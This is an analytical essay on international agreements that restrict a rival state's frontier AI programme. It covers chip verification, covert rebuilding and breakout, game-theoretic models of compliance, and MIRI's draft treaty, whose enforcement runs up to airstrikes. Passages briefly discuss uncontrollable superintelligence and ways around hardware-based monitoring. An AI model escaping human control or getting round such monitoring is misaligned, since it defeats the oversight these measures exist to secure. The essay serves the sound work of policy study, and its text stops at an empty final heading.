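# How to treat a rival whose frontier AI programme has been restricted by agreement, and what makes it rebuild

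## What it means to restrict a rival's AI programme by agreement

A settlement over artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement, negotiated or accepted under pressure, that limits what at least one party may build. States have made such agreements over armies, navies and nuclear programmes, but none over frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems and the work on their successors. Any claim about how an AI settlement would work therefore rests on draft proposals, theory or analogy with the older cases.

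Suppose that two states lead the world in AI and sign such an agreement. One, the restricted rival, must close its largest training projects, the long computing runs that produce new frontier models. The other, the leader, keeps the stronger position. A company could also be in either position. The leader has to decide whether to demand inspectors in every data centre or settle for written declarations, whether to share the benefits of its own AI, whether to offer the rival a way back to equal standing, and whether to accept limits on its own laboratories. Harsh treatment may leave the rival without the means to rebuild, but it may also give the rival a reason to try. The leader's strength does not guarantee that it will keep its own promises.

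Two groups have worked out in detail what an agreement between the leading AI powers might contain. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans AI training above a set scale and restricts research towards superintelligence until development can proceed safely, which could take decades. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not yet exist and that the deal would give up the American lead.

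The AI Futures Project, which earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Both proposals rely on the United States and China acting together, so neither involves a leader imposing terms on a defeated competitor. A third country might still see MIRI's draft as imposed, because MIRI expects the two powers to draw in reluctant states with benefits and, if those fail, sanctions. A government that signed for fear of sanctions would have accepted the agreement under pressure, even if its terms bound every country equally.

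### The parts of a frontier AI programme

A frontier programme needs specialised chips, data centres to house and power them, algorithms for training, the model weights that training produces, and people who know how to do the work. An outsider can control some of these much more than others.

Chips are the easiest to count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme, in which each party checks that the other complies, on this fact. Few firms make these chips, so the coalition could track new ones from the factory. Chips already in use are harder to find, and the draft would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of power consumption, inspections at short notice and whistleblowers. Inspectors can also remove the chips they find.

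Compute is often measured in H100-equivalents, the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. MIRI's draft would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices. Each performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Running at 40% of that speed, the 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, and the draft bans all training above that amount.

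A large data centre is hard to hide and simple to close because it is a building that needs a lot of electricity, but closing it may be unnecessary. The same chips can run existing models or train new ones. The first step in the MIRI scheme is to distinguish these uses, initially by giving inspectors ongoing physical access. A restricted rival could then keep its hardware and continue using its existing models.

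Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and a large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The rival can delete its weights in front of witnesses, but inspectors can count only what the rival shows them, so nobody can prove that no copy survives. An agreement can forbid the rival from keeping weights and set penalties if any are found.

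Algorithms are even harder to control, because they are ideas. MIRI's draft restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, and checks compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. People disagree about how much depends on this weaker form of control. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that limits on giant computing clusters would gain time but might not be enough, since researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to be superhumanly capable on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale and compute, in which case a cap on chips would slow the research as well. These are opinions from a comment thread, but if a small cluster is enough, counting large ones gives little reassurance. A participant in the same thread pointed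 out that once Washington and Beijing both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

An agreement can take away a rival's hardware more completely than its ability to use that hardware. A government can forbid researchers to work on frontier models, find them other jobs and let foreign inspectors interview them, but it cannot remove what they know. A rival that complies in full, surrendering its chips and erasing its weights, still has engineers who have built a frontier system.

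### Covert rebuilding, breakout and revanchism

Covert rebuilding means secretly restoring a forbidden programme while claiming to comply. The restricted rival might declare most of its chips but keep several thousand in an unmarked building and go on training there. Breakout means openly leaving or breaking the settlement and racing to restore the programme. The rival might, for example, expel the inspectors and resume the race in full view. A state that lawfully withdraws after giving notice and does not rebuild has not broken out. A state can also combine the two, rebuilding in secret until it has enough of a head start to leave openly.

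Revanchism is a policy of overturning a settlement that a state regards as unjust and recovering what it lost. The word comes from the French for revenge, and it described French people who wanted Alsace and Lorraine back from Germany after 1871. Revanchism is an aim, whereas covert rebuilding and breakout are actions, so a state can pursue it through diplomacy, propaganda or patient economic growth without using any forbidden chips.

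Whether a government rebuilds does not always show whether it wants to overturn the order. A government with no wish to overturn it may still rebuild in secret as insurance, because it suspects the leader of cheating or expects the leader to exploit its weakness later. Another may denounce the terms every year as a national humiliation but never rebuild, because inspectors would catch it, rebuilding would cost too much, or it values what it receives in return.

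A leader that misjudges why a rival is rebuilding can do harm. If a government built a hidden cluster out of fear, and the leader tightens the terms because it suspects a bid for revenge, the leader confirms that fear. Reassuring a government that does want revenge gives it more time to build. Physical verification can establish that a rival is rebuilding but not why, because the cluster looks the same to an inspector in either case.

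### Six features on which settlements differ

The words "harsh" and "lenient" cover at least six separate choices. MIRI's draft gives a concrete answer to most of them.

| Feature | What the terms must decide | In the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | How much of the programme must stop | No training above 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Duration | How long the limits last | Until development can proceed safely, potentially decades |
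| Reciprocity | Whether the leader accepts limits too | The United States and China both accept them |
| Inspection | Who may look at what, and how often | Continuing physical access to chips, plus interviews |
| Compensation | What a party receives for complying | Possible security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| Exit | How a party may leave, or how the limits may loosen | The parties can change the thresholds after the deal takes effect |

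Strict terms usually combine deep cuts, intrusive inspection, long duration and no compensation. Generous terms combine shallower or temporary limits with compensation, access to benefits or a path back to equal standing. Reciprocal limits also bind the leader, equally or in a fixed proportion.

MIRI's draft fits none of these bundles neatly. It is strict in three ways. It cuts deeply, with a ceiling of 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the compute that Scher and colleagues cite for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. Its inspections are intrusive, and it may last for decades. But it also restrains both of the strongest powers and offers benefits to those who join, so a critic of strict terms and a critic of one-sided terms would object to different parts of it.

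A leader could also demand that the rival stop all frontier training for five years, and compensate it for the lost business. Or it could impose a mild but permanent cap, with no compensation and no inspectors. The five-year ban is the more severe restriction, but the permanent cap may cause more resentment because it fixes the rival's lower rank without an end date.

Closer inspection can make looser limits possible, because a leader that can see what each chip is doing has less need to take chips away. The MIRI drafters argue, for example, that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would allow wider use of AI for safe purposes with fewer inspection visits. Inspection can also serve the rival's interests, since an innocent state under suspicion has no better way to clear itself.

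Compensation may not persuade a rival to accept restrictions if it comes after the rival has complied. Suppose the rival destroys its chips this year in exchange for ten years of access to the leader's AI. Once the chips are gone, the leader has less reason to keep providing access, and a rival that foresees this may refuse to sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, where a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break its promise. Promising more does not help if the rival doubts that the leader will keep its word.

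Separating these features also matters when interpreting past settlements. If a settlement combined deep cuts with weak inspection and no compensation and then collapsed, we cannot tell from the collapse alone which of these was at fault. People can cite the same case to blame either the deep cuts or the weak inspection.

### Where US-China talks stand in December 2026

As of December 2026, no settlement restricts any state's frontier AI programme. The limits China faces come from US export controls, which Washington imposes unilaterally. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened these controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China made no promise under these controls, so it breaks no agreement by developing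 its own chips.

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. President Donald Trump ruled out anything more ambitious, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

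The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump also said that both men favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* from iDNES.cz.

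Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, which was the most specific result of the talks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what either country may build.

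The formal dialogue is separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed 27 November for its next round, after a first round in September under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The report came before the leaders' meeting, so it does not show whether the round took place or what it produced. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

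Specialists expect little progress towards a settlement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. VOA reported him as saying that the United States is ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this would give up a race it still expects to win if it accepted a cap.

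## Why a restricted rival would rebuild, and when it would not

A government that has given up its frontier AI programme might want it back for four reasons. It may fear what the leader will do, resent its lower rank, hope to gain from a secret lead, or doubt that the agreement will last. Most governments would act on a mixture of these, but the leader still has to tell them apart, because a term of the agreement that weakens one motive can strengthen another.

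### Four motives and the terms that affect them

A frightened rival expects the leader to exploit its advantage by attacking, threatening or demanding further concessions. Deep cuts to the rival's programme increase this fear because they widen the gap in power, and the gap grows every year if the leader remains free to advance. Intrusive inspection also increases it if inspectors learn where the rival is weak. The leader can reduce the fear by restraining its own programme, offering security guarantees or restricting what inspectors see and pass on. Heavier penalties for cheating may deter a frightened government from rebuilding, but they give it no reason to feel safer.

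A resentful rival wants its standing back, whether or not it expects an attack. Unequal wording in the agreement, permanent limits and conspicuous foreign inspections remind its citizens of what they lost. An end date or a recognised route back to equal standing would remove part of the grievance. Payments might not, since they can look like a sign of dependence. Estimating how often humiliation leads governments to overturn a settlement would require statistical studies of past ones.

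A rival with no fear or grievance may still rebuild because it expects a secret programme to bring it wealth or power. The risk of detection, long rebuilding times, heavy penalties and compensation it would forfeit all weaken this motive. Limiting the leader as well can ease a rival's fear, but may increase what it could gain by cheating. If both sides have stopped training, a rival that secretly resumes has no competitor and could overtake the leader, whereas against a leader at full speed it might only narrow the gap.

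A rival that hedges would be content with the settlement if it lasted, but it rebuilds as insurance because the leader might withdraw after an election or a third country might build the forbidden system first. Deep cuts make the insurance more valuable, since a country that has destroyed everything would enter a renewed race with nothing. A short settlement does too, because an end date gives both sides a date to prepare for, even if it may soothe resentment. The leader could require long notice before withdrawal, or let the rival keep a declared reserve of idle chips under inspection. The reserve would reduce the need for a secret programme but make open breakout quicker.

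People who write about AI races disagree on whether gain or fear would be the stronger motive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute a set of payoffs to advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive field. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing therefore gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

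Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that picture. So do Katzke and Futerman (2024), who argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence carries such high risks of war, loss of control over the AI and extreme concentration of power at home that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Each would race only if it expected the other to race, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

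In a prisoner's dilemma the rival cheats for gain, so the leader has to rely on detection and penalties, whereas in a trust dilemma it cheats out of fear or as a hedge, so reassurance can work. The more hopeful case, the trust dilemma, depends on governments sharing Katzke and Futerman's view of the dangers. A government confident that it could control a superintelligence would face a prisoner's dilemma.

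Under a one-sided settlement, however, the leader keeps racing, and in both games the rival then does better by racing too. Inspection, penalties or compensation must outweigh that incentive.

### An illustrative model of the decision

A small model illustrates how these terms interact. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of real detection or rebuilding times for an AI programme.

Suppose the rival needs T years to rebuild, and the leader has a chance p of discovering the work in any one year. The chance that the rival finishes unseen is

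s = (1 − p)^T.

Let W be the value to the rival of finishing, L its value if the leader catches it, and C the value of complying. The rival rebuilds if

sW + (1 − s)L > C.

If a rival faces a 20% chance of detection each year and its project takes five years, its chance of finishing undetected is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If success is worth 100 (W), detection −50 (L) and compliance 0, rebuilding has an expected value of about −1, so the rival complies by a narrow margin. The table shows how the result changes when the other terms change and W and L stay fixed.

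| Case | p | T | C | Chance of finishing unseen | Value of rebuilding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 | −1 | Complies, barely |
| Faster rebuilding | 0.20 | 3 | 0 | 0.51 | 27 | Rebuilds |
| Harsh terms | 0.20 | 5 | −20 | 0.33 | −1 | Rebuilds |
| Harsh terms, better detection | 0.28 | 5 | −20 | 0.19 | −21 | Complies |
| Generous terms, weaker detection | 0.15 | 5 | 20 | 0.44 | 17 | Complies |

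In the third case the rival rebuilds because complying has become worse, although rebuilding is no more attractive than it was at the start. To restore compliance, the leader must raise the yearly chance of detection to about 0.28, lengthen the rebuilding time to a little over seven years, or increase the penalty from 50 to about 79.

Strict terms can do all of these things. Destroying chips raises T, intrusive inspectors raise p, and threatened sanctions lower L. But the same measures usually lower C as well, so the leader has to ask whether they deter more than they provoke. Generous terms raise C instead. In the last case the rival complies despite a 44% chance of getting away with cheating, because it has something to lose.

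Equivalently, the rival complies as long as s is no greater than (C − L)/(W − L). This threshold is one third at the starting point and one fifth under the harsh terms. If the leader punishes a rival that complies as severely as one that cheats, C equals L and the threshold falls to zero, so any chance of success justifies rebuilding. This happens when the leader keeps full sanctions in place after the rival has disarmed, and threatening the same sanctions for cheating then has no deterrent effect.

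False accusations also narrow the gap. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state may be punished even if it complies. Suppose an innocent rival at the starting point has a 10% chance of being treated as a cheat over the five years. Complying is then worth −5, and the rival does better by rebuilding. Inspections that catch more cheats by accusing more innocent parties can therefore increase cheating.

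The motives affect different terms in the model. Hope of gain raises W. Fear and resentment lower C, and may also raise W if the rival believes that success would restore its safety or rank. Hedging lowers C too. If a settlement is worth 0 to a disarmed rival when it lasts and −60 when it collapses, a 20% chance of collapse makes complying worth −12 on average.

The model treats a government as a single decision-maker with fixed values, though ministers, generals and laboratory directors would weigh the risks differently. It assumes a government would lose as much from detection in the first month as in the final month, when the rival might be close enough to finish in the open. It gives a half-rebuilt programme no value and leaves out open breakout. It also treats p and C as independent, though harsh terms might affect both. For example, engineers who think a settlement unjust may be less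 willing to report a hidden cluster.

### Why the leader's promises may not be enough

A rival has less reason to comply if it expects the leader to break its promises later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how this commitment problem can cause a war between states that understand each other's motives perfectly.

If one of two states will be much stronger next year, the other may choose to fight now, while its chances are better. Both would prefer a lasting bargain to a war, but both know that the rising state will be able to demand better terms once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the prospect of having to give way in peacetime is enough reason for the weakening state to fight, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded later.

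Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Suppose that a war gives the winner everything in dispute but destroys a fraction d of it. The leader would win with probability q today and with probability q + Δ after it has grown stronger. A rival that fights now can expect a share of (1 − q)(1 − d). A rival that waits must later concede what the leader could by then win in a war, (q + Δ)(1 − d), and keeps the rest. If the rival cares enough about the future, fighting now is better whenever

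Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the value and the two sides are evenly matched today, fighting now gives the rival an expected 0.40 of the original value. If the leader's chance of victory is going to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, waiting leaves the rival with 0.36, so it fights. If the chance will rise only to 0.7, waiting leaves it with 0.44, so it accepts the bargain. The rival fights when the expected rise is more than 25 percentage points.

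An AI settlement could produce such a shift by freezing one programme while the other continues to grow. The analogy is imperfect, because Fearon and Powell wrote about war, and a secret programme secures nothing until it succeeds. But the reasoning explains why a rival might refuse to sign, or break out early while it still has chips and experienced staff. A danger of war may also remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war over AGI is particularly plausible if a state will not, or cannot, commit in advance not to use the technology to dominate others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

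Fearon uses Finland in 1939 as an example of a concession that invites further demands. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the stronger position to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to credibly promise otherwise may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. A rival asked to surrender its largest data centres could reason the same way. It might be able to tolerate the immediate loss, but it would have less to bargain with when the leader came back with further demands.

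Powell describes a result of Fearon's that favours removing a rival's chips in stages rather than in one deep cut. In it, territorial bargaining never ends in war if every small concession changes the military balance only slightly. The risk of war arises when a concession causes a jump in that balance, as when one side gains a mountain pass. If war destroys a fixed share of the value at stake, only a relatively large jump is sure to cause fighting, again 25 percentage points if that share is a fifth.

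However, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out in *The Armed Peace* that gradual change leaves a declining state open to salami tactics, in which its opponent extracts one small concession after another. A staged settlement might avoid an early breach but still leave the rival steadily worse off.

Fearon saw a partial remedy in that a rising state may have good reason to limit its new strength or transfer some of it, because this removes the other side's reason to attack. He interprets in this way the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory was expected to let others gain too. In an AI settlement, the leader could cap its own compute or give the rival something that would be hard to take back.

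Leventoğlu and Slantchev also object that a large shift in power is not sufficient to cause war. In their model, peace fails when states cannot credibly threaten to inflict large enough losses on an attacker. Both sides want peace so much that they would settle as soon as they could once fighting began, so neither believes the other would fight for long. The same problem could weaken the penalty for secret rebuilding, because the rival may doubt the leader's threats as well as its promises. If the leader threatens a penalty of 50 but the rival expects it to settle for 30, rebuilding at the starting point in the model above is worth about 13 to the rival, so it goes ahead.

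### Inspection that makes the rival less safe

Coe and Vaynman partly support using more inspection to prevent secret rebuilding. They model one state that may arm and another that may monitor it. A deal can survive only if the reward for complying, multiplied by the chance of losing it if the first state arms, is worth at least as much to that state as the expected gain from arming, minus the cost. The faster a state can arm and the more it would gain, the closer the monitoring has to be.

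If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in their model, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is because the leader would notice cheating at once and could react as quickly as it would without a deal. The toy model gives a similar result, since even a rival that needs only three years to rebuild complies once p passes about 0.31.

Real inspectors, however, learn more than whether a state is complying. They may also learn where a site is vulnerable, who works there and what other weapons the state has. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that monitoring must be close enough to make cheating unattractive, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no arrangement will satisfy both sides.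 This trade-off between transparency and security is another commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it has learned.

An innocent state may therefore have good reason to obstruct inspectors. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars partly because its military stocks were dangerously low and it wanted to hide this. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq kept inspectors out of sensitive sites after 1991 because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow the regime. A leader that treats every refusal as proof of cheating will sometimes punish a rival that was only protecting itself.

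The trade-off also gives a state a reason to expel inspectors before it rebuilds. Expelling them invites an immediate response, whereas covert cheating might go unnoticed for a while, but it also prevents the leader from acting while the rival's sites are open to view. In Coe and Vaynman's model, open breakout is therefore attractive only when transparency has made attack more tempting for the leader.

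Better inspection procedures can sometimes ease the problem. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed American secrets. The eventual treaty relied on more limited visits. At one production site, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

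*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed processor, attached to each AI chip, that could provide verifiable information about how the chip had been used. Rivals might suspect that the processor contained a back door. One suggested solution is to fit two processors, one made by each bloc, and have the chip lock down if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure protecting the mechanism that compares the outputs.

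Coe and Vaynman also consider a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. Each side would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. The terms of a settlement can also reduce the need for inspection. Cheating on a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons changes the balance of power less than cheating on a total ban, so the looser limit needs less monitoring. By the same logic, a settlement that left the rival a substantial AI programme could work with fewer inspectors than one that left it nothing.

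The severity of the trade-off for AI would depend on what the settlement limits. Katzke and Futerman expect control of AI in general to fail, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and it will spread through the whole economy. They are more optimistic about controlling superintelligence projects, which they expect to require the very largest data centres and to be separate from civilian AI work. States could protect their secrets by keeping those training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if training were spread across many sites or algorithms became much more efficient. Inspectors would then have to visit many ordinary data centres, and the rival would have more to hide from them.

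### The advantage of breaking the agreement first

Some first moves leave the other side unable to punish them. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A promise of mutual restraint does not help, because the one who keeps it may be killed before he can punish the other for breaking it. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that chooses not to strike gives its opponent the advantage.

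Fearon doubts that this logic often causes wars by itself. In July 1914, European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes worse by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep. This is less reassuring for AI, because the technology changes quickly and restraint at one level of capability is weak evidence of restraint at the next.

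Aarne and Petrie estimate how large the advantage would have to be to break an AI agreement. They model two equal blocs and set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Losing the race is worth 0 to either bloc, and so is a catastrophe such as losing control of the AI. Cooperation is stable if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth at most 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first bloc to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. With quick detection, that chance would probably stay closer to 50%, because the other bloc could respond before a large lead develops.

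These values are assumptions. Aarne and Petrie base the risk of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They warn that the result is sensitive to the value of winning, and that raising this value from 1.5 to 2 lowers the threshold to about 56%. They also concede that states would probably prefer defeat by another country to a global catastrophe, which could make defection more tempting than it is in the model.

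Their model assumes a very equal deal, which a restricted rival would not have. If unequal terms reduce the value of cooperation to the rival from 1 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the chance of winning above which it would defect falls from 74% to 52%. But the rival also starts from behind. If the cuts reduce its chance of winning to 40%, defection is worth 0.54, less than the 0.7 from cooperation, so it still complies. Strict terms again have opposing effects, because they make cooperation less valuable to the rival and defection less likely to succeed.

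The method of enforcement also affects the first defector's chances. When an agreement relies on inspection alone, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the victim of a breach can respond quickly. The resulting race could also be very fast, because both sides could use those chips for training the agreement had forbidden. Rules built into the chips would prevent many breaches, but a party that found a way around them would gain a larger lead, since its opponent's chips would still be restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility might make states less willing to sign.

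They also assume, for simplicity, that any detected violation ends the agreement. Breaches range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. A War on the Rocks analysis of past arms control argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover if the violator had not gained too large an advantage. Discovering one secret data centre would raise suspicion of others, and the violator might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a time to dispel it.

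## The case for strict terms

Supporters of strict terms would rather take away a rival's ability to rebuild than guess why it might want to. The argument below combines points from different writers.

A rival's intentions can change, and nobody can inspect them. A government may sign in good faith and fall two years later, leaving its successor with whatever chips and staff it kept. Scher and colleagues therefore leave motives out of their draft agreement. Anyone who develops AI beyond its training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a laboratory could not excuse itself by saying it only wanted a better translation system.

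But the leader can count and remove much of what a rival needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a type of machine needed to produce them. If a country lost both its AI chips and its chip industry, Scher and colleagues think it might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, so a hostile new government could not quickly undo the loss.

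A single success may also be impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, because they expect that nobody could control it. On this view, even a small yearly risk of cheating becomes intolerable over a long settlement. If the chance that any secret project succeeds is 1% a year, the chance of at least one success over thirty years is about 26%. Inspectors would have to cut the yearly risk to 0.1% to bring that down to about 3%.

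If these premises are true, preventing the rival from rebuilding requires that it lack the means to do so and expect others to stop it if it tries.

The premises don't settle whether the leader should accept the same terms, which depends on what the irreversible danger is. If it is AI that nobody can control, the leader's laboratories are as dangerous as the rival's. If it is domination by the rival, a leader that trusts itself will want limits only on the rival. MIRI mainly fears uncontrollable AI and would restrict everyone. Dodge and Hochberg mainly fear Chinese power. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), their essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that the United States should restrict China's access to the technology and advance as fast as it can.

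### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft is the most detailed plan for strict enforcement. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Governments would register the location, type and, where available, serial number of these chips and update the list at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so that nobody could keep chips by reporting them broken.

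The limit of 16 chips is a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They chose 16 partly because 16 chips would need about two years to exceed the limit above which training is banned, even with faster low-precision arithmetic. They could still pass the monitoring threshold in about a week.

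Before starting a training run between those two thresholds, a developer would have to report its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Existing models need a separate rule, because many of their weights are already public and governments cannot stop people from using them. The draft would limit further training of these models to 10^23 operations. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

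Limits on chips would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of about 4 × 10^21 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. That run would fall below the monitoring threshold, and sixteen H100s could finish it in three days.

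The draft would therefore ban or supervise research on more efficient training, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. They acknowledge that a few people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

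### From a query to an airstrike

A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask the other for an explanation, which it would have to give within five days. The suspecting state could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, approved the visit, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours.

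If the Council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Except in emergencies, states would try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. After that they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or attack the facilities. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

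One state could take this last step, an attack, alone if it had credible evidence that another was breaking the limits to build superintelligence or was about to. The Council would review the attack afterwards. Letting one state act alone avoids a delay while governments debate, but that state might act on mistaken intelligence.

A state that left the agreement would not regain its freedom to build. It would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Even then, other states could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. A government that kept chips in reserve in case the agreement collapsed would therefore lose them when it thought it needed them.

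Yet Scher and colleagues decided against destroying all AI chips and the industry that makes them. Doing so would lengthen the time a state needed for breakout, but they judged that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of today's AI services, because inspectors could track chips and check their use. They mention other mechanisms that negotiators could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

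These limits also bind the United States and China, so the draft is strict without exempting the leader, but power over the agreement would be less equal. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each could veto its decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would approve other countries' larger training runs, but no other country's inspectors could approve American or Chinese ones. Challenge inspections would need the Council's unanimous consent, so either power could block a search of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and, in the last resort, the threat of force.

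### What "verification at gunpoint" means

A member of the MIRI team behind the draft uses the phrase "verification at gunpoint" for inspections that governments accept because they would otherwise lose their AI infrastructure. The researcher does not expect the inspectors to be armed, but argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would see an unexplained data centre as a threat to their own survival. They would threaten to destroy it unless its owner proved, to their satisfaction, that it was doing nothing dangerous.

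Under this threat, the inspected state has to prove its innocence. If existing methods could not prove it, the researcher expects governments to spend billions on better ones and, if those also failed, to accept more intrusive inspections. Innocent states may also refuse inspectors, as Britain did between the world wars, so an attack could hit a government that had kept its promises.

The readiness to use force goes back to a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, which called for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which discusses the article, says such plans assume that outsiders can recognise dangerous progress in time and that an attack will then prevent smarter-than-human AI. This assumption would fail if the builders had already copied the model's weights elsewhere or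 found an algorithm that ran on modest hardware.

The threat's credibility also depends on what the leaders making it believe about superintelligence. If they thought superintelligence was only a commercial advantage, they would be unlikely to risk a war over a rival's data centre, and the rival would know that.

### Sabotage without a treaty

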